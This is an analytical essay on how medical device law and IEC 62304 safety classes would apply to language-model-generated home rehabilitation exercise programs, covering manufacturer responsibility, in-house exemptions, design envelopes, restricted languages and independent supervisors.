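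Much of the paperwork looks easy to automate, but the requirements are much harder to automate. A computer can store versions and fill in test records more reliably than a tired engineer can.

In Therapist 20's prescription, the hold is a separate fifth step, so "each position" refers to movements in other steps. Her wording allows the program either to apply the hold to the rotations before it or to read the line aloud and have the patient repeat the rotations with holds. A test can confirm that the code follows one of these readings, but only the therapist knows which one she meant.

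Two other therapists in the study by Kim and colleagues changed the same exercise. Therapist 15 added "Lift your hand from the table, while stabilizing your elbow on the table." A program for this line should check the elbow, but the same check in Therapist 20's program would be an invented condition, so a manufacturer couldn't screen programs against a fixed list of forbidden conditions. Therapist 3 wrote "Take a break until you can begin again." A camera can't detect when the patient feels ready, so someone has to decide what the program should wait for instead, such as the patient saying she is ready.

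If verifying and releasing each program took ten minutes of a person's time, a company whose customers produced 2,000 programs a day would need about 333 hours of work each day, or 42 people working eight hours each. Patients might also leave the clinic before their software was ready.

The company could reduce this work and still follow the literal reading. It could verify the function library, the vision models and the headset application once, then treat each program as a new software item within that system. Each program would still need its own requirements, tests and release record, but these would cover only the new code and its connections to the rest of the system.

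### Who would be the manufacturer?

Somebody has to be responsible for releasing each program. It could be the company behind the generator, the hospital, or the therapist who wrote the prescription.

A company that sells the generator is the most likely manufacturer. In the EU, this follows fairly directly from the definition of a manufacturer, since the company has the code made and supplies it under its own name. In the United States, the company might describe its product as a tool with which therapists make their own software. FDA does not count anyone who only provides tools for developing apps, such as software development kits, as a manufacturer. But therapists never see the generated code, whereas programmers can inspect what they build with a kit. A company that sold the generator by subscription would be a manufacturer in any case.

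The exception fits suppliers of general-purpose parts better. FDA does not treat a phone maker as a device manufacturer merely because medical apps run on its phones, and the same should hold for a headset maker. The eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments* also exempts makers of general-purpose articles from federal registration if the articles are not labeled or promoted for medical use. A developer that sells a general-purpose language model could probably rely on similar reasoning.

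Even if the therapist counted as the author of the specifications, another party becomes the manufacturer if it assumes all responsibility for making and distributing the app. A company could do this in its contract with each clinic. It would then be responsible for a faulty rule about when a hold begins, while the therapist would remain responsible for prescribing the hold. This division seems fair because each would answer for the decisions they are trained to make.

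By contrast, a therapist who uses a general-purpose model to write programs for her own patients doesn't have to register with FDA or submit a premarket application if the exemption for licensed practitioners covers her. FDA's policy leaves this unclear, because it lists physical and occupational therapists among health care professionals but doesn't name them in the exemption. If they do qualify, a therapist who can't read code would, oddly, have fewer duties than a company full of engineers.

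Under another section of US federal law, govinfo's *Practice of medicine*, nothing in the device statute limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer "any legally marketed device" to a patient for any condition. A therapist may therefore use a legally marketed exercise app for a condition its maker never mentioned. But the section doesn't settle whether a program that a model has just written is legally marketed. It probably is if the generator is the device, and probably isn't if each program is a new device. Hospital staff face the same problem with their exemption from registration, which covers services they provide through "a previously manufactured device".

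### Software made within a hospital

Article 5(5) of the EU Medical Device Regulation exempts hospitals from most of the regulation for devices they make and use only within the same health institution. They must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, run a quality management system, document the design and publish a declaration. They must also show that no equivalent device on the market meets the needs of the patient group.

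Home exercise is the main obstacle. The Medical Device Coordination Group accepts that staff may use in-house software remotely, and a hospital could argue that it is treating the patient remotely while she exercises at home. But the group's examples of devices that do not qualify include a brace that patients can adjust at home and apps that patients can use outside the institution, for instance to enter data that a professional uses later. A home program that reports to a therapist is so similar to these apps that the argument would probably fail.

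A program for a headset that stays in the hospital's therapy room could qualify, but the other conditions would still be difficult to meet. The Californian researchers judged that conventional software could have handled 22 of their 40 prescriptions, so a hospital might find it hard to justify making its own programs for similar exercises. If a company later sold a CE-marked generator that met the same patients' needs, the hospital would have to start moving to it.

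The public declaration is poorly suited to generated programs. The hospital must identify its in-house devices, and the group's template has a table for their names, risk classes and intended purposes. If every program were a separate device, a hospital that generated 50 a week would add about 2,600 entries a year. Authorities can also ask how many units of a device the hospital made in a given period. The group seems to have assumed that a hospital would make many copies of one design, but here each program would be a new design with a single copy.

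The exemption also excludes manufacture on an "industrial scale", a term the law doesn't define. The group advises considering the volume, the commercial aspects and the manufacturing process, and making no more devices than patients need. A generator makes one program per prescription, so it would not produce a surplus, but an authority might still object to an automated process with a large output.

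Some hospitals may not realise that this applies to them. The Belgian medicines agency (AFMPS) visited eight randomly chosen hospitals for its *Action thématique logiciels in-house* (2023). Three wrote their own software, mostly for administration, and only one had made a medical device, a module that assigned intensive care patients to risk classes. The hospitals generally knew little or nothing about the in-house rules. The sample is small, but language models have since made it much easier for staff to write software. A hospital whose device doesn't meet the in-house conditions has all the duties of an ordinary manufacturer, and for most software it needs a notified body.

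The exemption may soon widen. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules. The proposal would let health institutions supply devices to each other and would remove the condition that no equivalent device exists, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, from the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, adds that such transfers would have to be in the interest of public health. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament was due to vote on the proposal in December 2026. Neither change would by itself extend the exemption to patients exercising at home.

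### Settings and code

Clinical staff often change what a device does without creating a new device. A nurse sets the rate on a drug pump, a doctor approves a radiotherapy plan, and a pharmacist types a child's weight into a dosing spreadsheet. Releasing each of these changes as new software would take a lot of work and probably make patients no safer. An opponent of treating each generated program as new software can reasonably ask why a therapist's prescription should be different.

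An earlier draft of the EU guidance, on the website of the European hospital pharmacists' association EAHP (2024), partly supports this objection. It describes a significant modification by a hospital as one that the manufacturer did not intend and that affects the product's conformity. A company that sells a generator intends therapists to create programs with it, so a new program would not be a significant modification under this definition. The final guidance refers to modifying a device "in order to create a new device", which leaves open when a modified device counts as new.

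The usual reply is that a setting chooses among sequences of steps that engineers have already tested, while generated code creates new ones. In a library app, setting the hold to three seconds changes one number in a comparison that engineers tested before release. A generated program might use a different comparison, such as one that restarts the count whenever the hand moves slightly. A patient with a tremor would then never complete the hold, and no engineer would have seen the rule that caused this.

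The same difference exists within a spreadsheet that calculates doses. A pharmacist who enters a patient's weight is using the calculator, but one who rewrites the dose formula has made a different calculator, which the hospital should check before anyone relies on it.

This reply is convincing even when the patient would notice no difference. Therapist 20's hold might feel the same in a library app and in a generated program, but only the library company would have tested it. Intending therapists to create new programs doesn't make up for the lack of testing, because a company can intend this without knowing whether the programs work.

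The difference also matters when the therapist revises a prescription. If she changes three seconds to five in a library app, the rest of the program stays the same. A generator might rewrite the whole program and change the rule for when the palm counts as facing up, even though she didn't change that part of the prescription. The company could avoid this by letting the model edit only the code for the changed instruction.

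The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, though. If a company offered 50 tested exercise steps and let the therapist arrange any ten in any order, with repeats, she could make 50^10 different programs, or nearly 100 quadrillion, using only tested steps. Nobody could test all of these programs, and testing each step separately would not reveal every problem, because a lift that is easy by itself may strain a shoulder after nine other lifts.

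A generated program might only combine tested functions in a familiar order and differ little from a choice of settings. Whether the therapist picks from a menu or writes a sentence therefore matters less than whether the company can show in advance that every program she could produce is safe.

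## The view that generated programs can be kept within limits tested in advance

Makers of fitted medical devices already have to show that products they haven't designed yet will be safe. A company that prints jaw implants, for example, can test the largest, thinnest and most heavily loaded implants it is willing to make, and refuse orders outside that range. On the middle view, a company could treat exercise software the same way. The generator would write a new program for every patient, but only within a range the company had validated before the first sale.

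### Three kinds of personalized device

IMDRF sorts devices intended for a particular person into three categories. Its *Definitions for Personalized Medical Devices* (2018) sets out the tests for belonging to each, and its *Personalized Medical Devices* (2023) recommends how to regulate them. Neither document is law, but Citeline's *Regulating Custom-Made Devices Under EU MDR* reports that EU guidance distinguishes between the same three categories.

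| | Custom-made | Patient-matched | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the device comes to fit one person | The maker follows a health professional's written request, which gives specific design characteristics | The manufacturer fits the design to the patient's anatomy, within limits it has validated | Someone adjusts a mass-produced device by following the manufacturer's validated instructions |
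| Who is responsible for the design | The health professional | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Approval before sale | Some exemptions in many countries | The usual requirements | The usual requirements |
| IMDRF's example | An artificial neck disc for a man 7 feet 2 inches tall | A helmet that shapes an infant's skull | A sleep apnoea mouthpiece that softens with heat to fit the teeth |
| Closest exercise software | A program that an engineer writes to a therapist's detailed design | A generated program within tested limits | A library app with adjustable settings |

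The same kind of product can fall into different categories. In one of IMDRF's examples, a surgeon orders a printed hip socket to bridge areas of missing bone. The gaps are wider than any the manufacturer has tested, and the screws would go in untested places, so the socket counts as custom-made. If the order had stayed within the tested limits, the socket could have counted as patient-matched.

### Which category a generated program resembles

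A company might prefer the custom-made category because of its exemptions. A prescription is a health professional's written request for one patient, and it addresses that patient's condition. The company would probably have to give each patient a statement naming the therapist and listing any safety requirements the program didn't meet, but software could fill in most of the statement.

The argument fails because the therapist does not specify enough of the design characteristics. IMDRF does not accept a CT scan alone as a design. The surgeon must also specify details such as plate thickness and screw position. Therapist 20 specified a three-second hold, which is more than a scan provides, but the generator chose the details that distinguish one monitoring program from another.

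Custom-made devices are also only for patients whose needs no product on the market can meet, which would rule out prescriptions that conventional software could handle. IMDRF says the exemptions for these devices are not meant for trying out new technologies, and has noticed "questionable use" of them as 3D printing has spread.

The patient-matched category fits better. In IMDRF's closest example, a manufacturer trains a surgeon to use software that tailors a model of a jaw implant to the patient. The software keeps the model within validated limits, and the manufacturer prints the implant and is responsible for it. A therapist using a generator would be in much the same position as this surgeon.

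But the definition requires a match to the patient's anatomy, and a prescription only describes what she should do, so a generated program would not be a patient-matched device under the present wording. Regulators would have to extend the category or borrow its methods.

### Setting a design envelope

A design envelope is the range that a manufacturer has validated in advance. A second IMDRF guide titled *Personalized Medical Devices* (2023), on production verification and validation, explains how to set one. The manufacturer lists everything that can vary, such as dimensions, materials and conditions of use. It sets a minimum, a maximum and the smallest step between values for each numerical variable, and lists the permitted options for the others. It then identifies the worst-case designs within these limits and tests them.

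The limits for seated arm exercises might allow holds of one to ten seconds, up to 20 repetitions and objects of up to 500 grams. The worst case could combine the heaviest object, the longest hold and an outstretched arm, in a room so dim that the vision models respond slowly. If patients can safely do that exercise, lighter and shorter versions should be safe too.

Two of IMDRF's smaller recommendations would also suit exercise software. IMDRF advises manufacturers to set an expiry date for the scan used to design a device, for instance six months for a face plate, or three if the patient's skeleton is still growing. An exercise program could expire too, since a patient may be much stronger six weeks after her therapist prescribed it. IMDRF also advises against testing automatic image-processing software on the data used to develop it. A company would likewise have to keep the example programs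 in its system prompt out of its tests.

However, the guide excludes devices that a manufacturer personalizes through their software. IMDRF doesn't explain why, but caution is justified because small changes affect software less predictably than hardware. A bone plate slightly thinner than a tested one is slightly weaker, so engineers can predict its strength from the plates they have tested. A program that differs from a tested one by a single character can behave completely differently. If the model writes "<" instead of ">", a hold may end as soon as it begins. Testing the extremes is therefore useful only if programs can't vary in unpredictable ways.

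### Making devices where the patient is treated

Hospitals increasingly print devices themselves, and IMDRF has proposed a way to regulate this. A company would sell a "medical device production system", which combines the materials, software, equipment and instructions with the device they produce. Such a system resembles a generator even more closely. The company would have to validate both the process and the resulting device, and the system's risk class would depend mainly on that device.

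On this view, the exercise software generator is the production process, the program it generates is the device, and the therapist operates the process. This combines parts of the two previous views. Each program counts as a device, but the company has validated it in advance as one of a known type, so it needs no separate approval.

The proposal covers only systems that make a specific type of device. IMDRF says it does not want to approve a tool for "universal manufacture". A generator for seated arm exercises in adults might qualify, but one that accepted any exercise for any patient probably wouldn't.

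A hospital that uses a production system outside its intended use takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities for the new use. This may be reasonable for a printer, because staff would usually know they had loaded a different material or design. But a therapist typing ordinary sentences could exceed a generator's limits without noticing, so the software itself would have to enforce them.

### A three-second hold within fixed limits

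The example below uses illustrative numbers to show how a company could do this for a three-second hold. The model writes only the first part.

```
GENERATED PROGRAM (new for each prescription)
    say("Turn your palm up and hold it for 3 seconds.")
    result = hold(position = PALM_UP, seconds = 3)
    record(result)

LIBRARY FUNCTION hold (same for every patient)
    held = 0
    repeat for each sensor reading:
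        if the palm is within 20 degrees of position:
            add the time since the last reading to held
        if the palm has been out of position for over half a second:
            held = 0
        if held has reached seconds:
            return COMPLETE

CHECK BEFORE START (same for every patient)
    reject the program if it calls a function outside the library
    reject the program if a hold is under 1 or over 10 seconds

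SUPERVISOR (separate program, same for every patient)
    if the patient says "stop",
    or 15 seconds have passed since hold began without a result:
        end the generated program
        say("Stop and rest your arm.")
```

A patient with a slight tremor can complete this hold, because the function ignores interruptions of up to half a second. If she can't turn her palm far enough, the function never returns a result, and the supervisor stops the exercise after 15 seconds.

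### A restricted language

A restricted programming language leaves out the constructs that make programs hard to predict. A version for exercise software might allow only a sequence of steps, a fixed number of repetitions and a choice between two steps. The model couldn't write an endless loop because the language would have no way to express one.

The Californian programs were in Scenic, a language designed for describing physical scenes, mainly to test and train systems such as self-driving cars. Despite this specialized purpose, a Scenic program may contain almost any code. Fremont and colleagues' *Scenic* (2020) lists ordinary conditions, loops and functions among the language's building blocks. The main restriction is that a program can't choose between actions based on a random value. The designers added this rule to generate scenes more efficiently, not to make them safer, and it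 doesn't apply to behaviors, the parts of a program that act while a scene is running.

Scenic is embedded in Python, a general-purpose programming language, according to slides by Seshia (2020), who later supervised the system's development in the Californian study. Scenic's *Language Reference* refers readers to the Python manual for details of functions and loops. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, a program can import Python modules. Python has standard modules for deleting files and contacting other computers, so a generated program could in principle do both.

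In the study, the limits were instructions in the system prompt. Kim and colleagues describe no mechanism that would reject a program that violated them. Other researchers also rely on instructions. The prompt in *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, gives the model a guide to Scenic and adds: "PLEASE STRICTLY FOLLOW THE SYNTAX. DO NOT HALLUCINATE." A model will usually follow such instructions, but a manufacturer can't count them as limits because the model may not always do so.

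Enforcing a limit is technically easy. Pydantic's *Python language / parser* describes Monty, a restricted version of Python that rejects certain constructs before any code runs. According to its error message, Monty does "not yet support" these constructs, so a later version might accept them. A manufacturer would have to stay on one version of Monty or maintain its own list of constructs to reject.

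### A closed library of functions

The library in the study supplied sensor data, and the model had to build its own monitoring rules from it, such as when a palm counts as facing up. In the pseudocode, engineers have written that rule once, inside `hold`, and can test it on hundreds of recordings before any therapist uses it.

This would prevent many of the invented conditions that the Californian team found. For example, a model couldn't wrongly require the elbow to stay on the table, because `hold` has no setting for the elbow. It could still set the wrong position or number of seconds, or leave out the hold.

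*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) recommends a similar division of work for construction safety. It assessed safety tools written by language models and found that logical errors often occur in code that runs without any error message. It recommends using models to interpret informal descriptions and extract values from them, but leaving safety-critical calculations to code that people have already audited. Google's physiotherapy proposal applies this division strictly, since its model only fills in a record. A closed library is less strict because the model can still combine the functions in a new order.

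### Checks before the program starts

The check in the pseudocode compares each hold with the limits of the envelope. In a restricted language, a checker can also calculate properties of the whole session. A program with 12 steps, each repeated at most ten times with each repetition lasting at most 15 seconds, can't run for more than 30 minutes. The checker could also add up how long the patient will hold her arm above her shoulder and reject the program if the total is too high.

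These calculations depend on the restrictions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether it will finish. A checker for unrestricted Scenic code would therefore have to reject some harmless programs or accept some that never finish.

Other industries already check code against fixed rules. MISRA C++, for example, is a set of rules for safety-critical software written in C++. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) counted violations of these rules in code from five language models, using a tool that examines code without running it. Each model wrote code to calculate a checksum, a number used to detect whether data has changed in transmission. Checking code against such rules can find error-prone constructs, but not a hold that lasts five seconds when the therapist asked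 for three. To find that error, the checker would also have to compare the program with the prescription, and how reliably it could do so is a separate question.

### Fixed limits while the program runs

The supervisor is meant to handle problems that appear only during the exercise, such as a camera losing sight of the arm. The study's programs already moved on when a time limit ran out, but such a limit is dependable only if the model can't omit it or make it too long, such as ten minutes.

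In Scenic, a program can run an action for a set number of seconds, and outer code can interrupt inner code (*Dynamic Scenarios*). A company could therefore write code with a time limit and a stop command, and wrap every generated program in it.

But this wrapper would fail if the program entered an endless loop without a command to wait. Scenic checks for interruptions at each time step, and the program would never reach the next one, so the stop command wouldn't work. Scenic's built-in requirements wouldn't protect the patient either. If a program violates one, Scenic normally discards the simulation and generates another, which is harmless for virtual cars but doesn't help a patient who is in the middle of a movement.

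The supervisor should therefore be a separate program with its own timer and its own access to the microphone. This separation could also affect the safety class, because only measures outside the software count under IEC 62304. The supervisor should offer a button as well as a voice command, since some patients can't speak clearly after a stroke.

Even a separate supervisor needs accurate information about what the patient is doing. Fifteen seconds is generous for a three-second hold but may be too short for taking a coin out of a wallet, so the time limit has to depend on which library function is running. If the model writes a program that calls `say("Keep your palm up")` and then a function that waits for the other hand to move, the supervisor would apply the limit for the other hand, and the patient might keep her palm up for much longer than her therapist intended. The supervisor also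 can't protect her from a program that moves on too soon unless the supervisor enforces a minimum time for each step.

### Why a language model is not like a compiler

Engineers already rely on software that writes software. Compilers translate human-written code into instructions for a processor, and other code generators turn engineering diagrams into programs for aircraft and cars. Manufacturers validate these tools rather than reading all of their output. They run each tool on many inputs, record its version and known faults, and test it again after an update. They test more thoroughly if a fault in the tool could go undetected in later tests and cause serious harm.

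Engineers can also check each translation instead of relying on the compiler. In translation validation, a second program compares the compiler's output with the original code and tries to prove that they do the same thing. If it can't, the engineers don't use that output, even though it may be correct. The compiler can be very complicated, or even unreliable, as long as the checker is sound.

This seems ideal for a language model, which is both, although the checker needs an exact meaning on each side of the translation. Code has an exact meaning, but a checker can't prove that a program matches a sentence with several reasonable readings, such as Therapist 20's.

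Validating the model as a tool is also difficult. IMDRF defines process validation as showing that a process "consistently produces a result or product meeting its predetermined requirements". A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prescription can produce different programs. A company could reduce this variation by fixing the model's version and turning off the random choices.

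Making the generator return the same program for identical text would not make it much more predictable, since therapists will rarely write the same prescription twice. A compiler applies the same rule to a three-second hold as to a five-second one, so a test of one is good evidence about the other. A language model might write a different program if the therapist wrote "count to three" instead of "hold for three seconds".

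A company could instead split the translation into two steps. The language model would turn the prescription into a short program in the restricted language, and ordinary code would turn that program into the software on the headset. Engineers could validate the second step like any compiler, because the restricted language has an exact meaning. To check the first step, fixed code could translate the short program back into plain sentences, such as "The patient holds her palm up, within 20 degrees, for 3 seconds." The therapist would confirm that they match what she meant. She would still have to notice any mistake, but she could read the rule without knowing how to program.

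### What the limits would cost

Every limit may exclude something a therapist wants. The 18 prescriptions that conventional software couldn't handle show how much personalization would be at risk.

Changes of order would be easy to handle. Therapist 16, for instance, had the patient move beads from a bowl to a towel and then back, which a restricted language can express if the library can already monitor picking up and releasing a bead. New equipment also looks like less of a problem than the study's count of six prescriptions suggests. Five of the six used cubes, tongs or a scoop, all of which appear in the team's worksheets for other exercises. Only the rubber band and finger web that Therapist 8 suggested appear in none of them.

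Leaving conditions out of the language would be a greater loss. Six of the 18 prescriptions contained one, so the language could then handle at most 34 of the 40, or 85%, which is still far more than the 55% for conventional software. The real figure would probably be lower, because the library might also lack some movements in the other prescriptions.

The company may not have to give up conditions, though. All six depend on something the patient feels: pain, the weight of an object, or how hard the exercise is. The headset can't measure these, so the language would need only one kind of condition. When the patient says that something is too heavy, too easy or painful, the program would go to another tested step. Each condition can double the number of possible routes through a program, so five could create 32, and the company would have to limit how many conditions a program may contain.

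Other prescriptions conflict with the idea of an envelope itself. Therapist 8 wanted to allow extra resistance if the exercise wasn't challenging enough, but set no maximum. Another prescription had the patient practise picking up a coin, but gave no number of repetitions. A checker could ask the therapist for a number in both cases, which would take a moment and might improve the prescription.

Therapist 14 is a harder case because she changed the exercise on her worksheet from reaching across a table to lifting a cube to the shoulder. A company that had validated only tabletop reaching would have to refuse the change, because lifting against gravity strains the arm differently. The refusal would be consistent with the tested limits, but only the therapist had assessed this patient.

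Instead of refusing such an instruction, the software could read it aloud without monitoring the exercise and wait for the patient to say that she has finished. The therapist would keep her wording and lose only the report on that step. However, the company would have no control over the exercise itself. The software would also read out an instruction to lift a five-kilogram weight, and only the therapist's judgement would protect the patient, as with a paper worksheet. The company could record which instructions most often went unmonitored and write library functions for them, but it would have to test each function and extend the envelope before therapists could use it.

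## Which safety class a generated program would receive

Under IEC 62304, a company selling an exercise generator would have to choose a safety class before knowing which exercises therapists would prescribe, or for whom. Class A or B seems right for a patient like the one in the Californian study, but the same generator could need class C for a patient who has just had a tendon repaired.

### Four failures and the harm they could do

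The table lists four ways a program could fail a patient who has a weak arm but normal sensation and handles light objects while sitting at a table. Kim and colleagues observed the errors behind the first three. The fourth did not occur in their study, but a program could omit a line such as Therapist 3's "Stop if there is any pain", so a manufacturer would have to consider it.

| Failure | Possible cause | Hazardous situation | Plausible harm | Control outside the software |
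|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't recognise a completed hold | The vision model loses sight of the arm | The patient keeps her arm raised while she waits | Tired or strained muscle | The therapist teaches her to lower the arm when it tires |
| The program accepts an incomplete movement | The vision model mistakes a half-finished movement for a finished one | She starts the next movement before she has the object under control | Dropped object, bruise | The therapist chooses light, soft objects and tells her to finish each movement |
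| The program checks an invented condition | The language model adds a rule, such as keeping the elbow on the table | She strains to repeat a movement she has already done correctly, and her therapist receives a false "incomplete" | Strained muscle, or an unsuitable change of treatment | The therapist asks her about failed steps before changing anything |
| The program omits the pain warning | The language model drops the line | She exercises through pain | Sore or strained joint | The therapist gives the warning in person and on paper |

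Each failure can contribute to a hazardous situation, but none of the resulting harms is serious. The remaining step in the decision tree is to determine whether the risk is acceptable once the company has taken into account the controls in the last column. The program is class A if the risk is acceptable for all four failures, and class B if it is unacceptable for any of them.

The company has to assume that the software will fail, but not that the failure will hurt the patient. Medical Device HQ, a training provider, calls this one of the most misunderstood points in the field.

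For the first row, the company could test how many patients would hold on too long. The Johner Institute says that controls that rely on people usually need usability tests. The company could ask 60 patients to hold up a cup, deliberately delay the next instruction, and stop the test before anyone was at risk. If all 60 lowered the arm in time, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of similar patients would hold on too long. Some patients probably would hold on too long, because they would think the software was still measuring them.

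Each company sets its own criteria for whether 5% is acceptable, so two companies with the same generator and test results could choose different classes.

The invented condition is the hardest of the four to control from outside. The therapist relies on the report because she wasn't there, so she has little reason to doubt a single "incomplete". Unless the company can show that therapists check such results, class B is the safer choice even for this patient.

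### Injuries in home and digital exercise

Remote rehabilitation appears to injure few people. *The Safety of Telerehabilitation* (Shnitzer, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 randomized trials and counted 201 adverse events in 65,352 sessions, or about 3 per 1,000. The control groups, most of which received usual care or rehabilitation at a centre, had 4.6 per 1,000. No trial reported a serious event related to the remote rehabilitation.

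The rate varied widely with the patients' condition:

| Patients | Adverse events per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| Musculoskeletal conditions | 0.5 |
| Heart conditions | 2.8 |
| Neurological conditions other than stroke | 5.8 |
| Stroke | 6.1 |

These figures are reassuring but incomplete. Only nine of the trials described how severe the events were, and only 11 reported whether the rehabilitation had caused them. In 34 trials, staff took precautions such as monitoring vital signs or calling patients at set times. The review also excluded home programs that no therapist monitored or adjusted.

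Even if there were truly no serious injuries in the 65,352 sessions, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about one in 22,000 sessions. At that rate, a company whose patients completed 100,000 sessions a day would have four or five serious injuries daily.

An earlier review by much the same team, *Adverse events associated with the delivery of telerehabilitation across rehabilitation populations* (Yau, Chan and colleagues, 2024), found 295 adverse events in 84,534 sessions. Shnitzer and colleagues took most of their trials from the same search, so the two reviews are not independent evidence.

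Smaller studies give a better idea of what goes wrong. *Telerehabilitation's Safety, Feasibility, and Exercise Uptake in Cancer Survivors* reports 27 minor cases of muscle or joint pain or strain, the kind of harm listed in the hazard table. One patient also fell, without injury, while exercising unsupervised at home. One of the trials that Shnitzer and colleagues reviewed found a possible link between a fall and ReHub, an interactive exercise system.

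Sensor failures have also occurred without harming anyone. *Feasibility, acceptability, and functional outcomes of a home-based exergaming telerehabilitation program* describes a pilot study of exercise games in which the sensors had trouble with seated exercises and with people who used walking frames. But a trained caregiver attended every session, and staff paused the program for anyone affected while they fixed the problem.

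To choose a safety class, a manufacturer needs to know how often patients get hurt after the software has failed. None of these studies reports that rate, because they count injuries over all sessions, including the many in which nothing failed. They are more useful for identifying the patients who need special care.

### The same program for other patients

Suppose a program tells a patient to lift a cup and hold it up, then is late in telling them to lower it. The table shows how the likely safety class of the same code depends on the patient.

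| Patient | What is different | Worst plausible harm | Class without further controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arm, normal sensation, seated | She can feel the strain and lower her arm | Strained muscle | A or B |
| Stroke with loss of feeling in the arm | She may not notice the strain | Strained muscle | B |
| Tendon repaired two weeks ago | A small overload may tear the repair | Another operation | C |
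| High risk of falling, exercising on her feet | She may lose her balance as she tires | Broken hip | C |
| Heart disease | A long hold raises her blood pressure | Dangerous heart rhythm | C |

The risk of a fall depends on the prescription as well as the patient, because the same woman would be much less likely to break her hip if she did the exercise sitting down.

Heart patients have such events during rehabilitation programs, though exercise may not be the cause. *Telerehabilitation Approaches for People with Chronic Heart Failure* describes one trial with three episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In another trial, the rate of adverse events was 1.56% during exercise and 1.04% immediately afterwards.

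Controls outside the software can lower its class. A splint could keep the load off the repaired tendon, or a caregiver could stand beside the patient who might fall. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software drops from class C to class A, because severity matters only when the risk is unacceptable. If a padded floor turned a likely fracture into a bruise but the risk was still unacceptable, the software would drop to class B.

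A therapist who avoids prescribing strenuous exercise two weeks after surgery makes harm less likely. But a software failure can change the exercise she chose, for instance by turning a two-second hold into a 20-second one. Her caution protects the patient from such a failure only if the faulty version is harmless too.

### Classing the generator by its most dangerous prescription

The simplest solution is to give the whole generator the class of the most dangerous prescription it accepts. A generator that accepted any exercise for any patient would be class C. The company wouldn't have to prove that any external control worked, and an auditor would have little to dispute.

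The Johner Institute recommends meeting the class C requirements anyway. It considers detailed design and unit testing part of professional development, and warns that discussing the class can take more time than a lower class would save. This is good advice for the function library and the headset application, which engineers write once.

It is less convincing for the generated programs. If each program counted as new software, the company would need a detailed design and unit checks for every prescription, even one for a patient with a healthy heart to squeeze a pair of tongs at a table. Software could produce much of this documentation, but the extra work would do little for that patient's safety.

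### Restricting the intended use

The company could instead exclude the patients and exercises that lead to class C. It might sell the generator only for seated arm exercises with light objects, for adults with no recent surgery and no unstable heart condition.

Some exercise apps already screen their users. Kaia, an app for low back pain described in *Implementing Systematically Collected User Feedback to Increase User Retention*, asks new users about warning signs such as a spinal infection. Anyone who reports one can continue only after declaring that a doctor has examined them and found no reason to avoid exercise, so the safeguard depends on the user's honesty.

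A restriction works because the intended use determines which hazardous situations the company has to analyse. But the company must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a therapist using the software with an excluded patient. This is easy to foresee because many people who have had a stroke also have heart disease, so therapists would often meet patients who needed the software but fell outside its intended use. Excluding standing exercises is probably more practical than excluding everyone with a heart condition.

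A therapist could confirm before each prescription that the patient meets the conditions. That would be a healthcare procedure outside the software, so it could count towards a lower class if the company showed that therapists didn't just click through the questions. If the software itself blocked unsuitable patients, such as those with a repaired tendon, the blocking function would be class C.

### Separating a safety component

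A third possibility is for engineers to write and test a small protective component once, so that the generated program needs less work. The supervisor described in the previous section, which ends an exercise after a time limit, is such a component. Whether it lowers the generated program's safety class depends largely on where it runs.

According to the Johner Institute, lowering the class of an entire software system requires independent hardware. The company could, for example, give the patient a wristband that has its own motion sensor and timer and vibrates when she has held her arm up for too long. The wristband's software would then be class B, and late instructions would no longer keep the headset software out of class A.

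A supervisor on the headset is cheaper but gives a weaker argument for a lower class. Under the institute's guide to safety classes, a component that monitors another part of the same software system counts as protection, but not as a reason for a lower class. The institute's article on separation seems less strict. It gives the example of one component that calculates a radiation dose and another that checks the dose before accepting it. The institute considers the two separate enough to protect against calculation errors, unless the first component can also crash the second.

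If a generated program gets stuck, a supervisor running as an independent process on the same processor can probably detect this and react. But if the program uses up the headset's memory and everything freezes, the supervisor stops too, possibly while the patient's arm is in the air. A company that wants a lower class should therefore run the supervisor on separate hardware.

Even a separate supervisor would prevent only some of the harm in the hazard table. It can limit how long a patient holds a position, enforce a minimum time for each step, and play a fixed pain warning before every session, whatever the language model wrote. It can't correct a false report to the therapist or stop a patient who loses her balance from falling. The generated program would stay in class C for a patient at high risk of falling who exercised on her feet with nobody there to help.

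### Classing each program separately

The company could also treat every program as a separate software item with its own class. Programs would be easy to separate if they ran on different patients' headsets. The function library and vision models would still need the highest class of any program that used them.

The right class depends on facts that may not be in the prescription. For example, a therapist might write "Lift the cup and hold it for five seconds" without noting that the patient had surgery two weeks ago. The therapist would have to supply this information, and someone would have to document the reason for assigning any class below C.

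A form could collect the facts and a fixed table could assign the class. But if the form or the table contained an error, a high-risk patient could receive a program that had too little testing. The class could also become wrong without any change to the code, for example if a patient developed a heart condition partway through the program.

Combining restriction with separation seems the most defensible approach. The company would accept only seated exercises with light objects, exclude patients with recent surgery or unstable heart disease, put the timer on a separate device, and treat every generated program as class B. Each program would then need unit checks, most of which could be automatic, but no detailed design. To justify class A, the company would also need evidence that false reports rarely lead therapists to make harmful changes to treatment.

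### Would two levels make the choice easier?

The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would merge classes B and C into level II. A company would then no longer need to decide whether a late instruction was more likely to strain a muscle or tear a tendon, because either injury would normally put the software in level II.

But the patient in the Californian study is on the boundary between classes A and B, which would become the boundary between the two levels. Level II is stricter than class B, so a company would have even more reason to argue that a sore muscle is negligible, or that patients reliably lower their arms.

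FDA also uses two levels, Basic and Enhanced, but they determine how much software documentation a company submits before sale, not how much it has to produce. In the FDA webinar *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance*, Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras (2023) explain that a device needs Enhanced documentation if a failure of any software function could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. The company must judge this before it applies any risk control measures, and the level covers the whole device.

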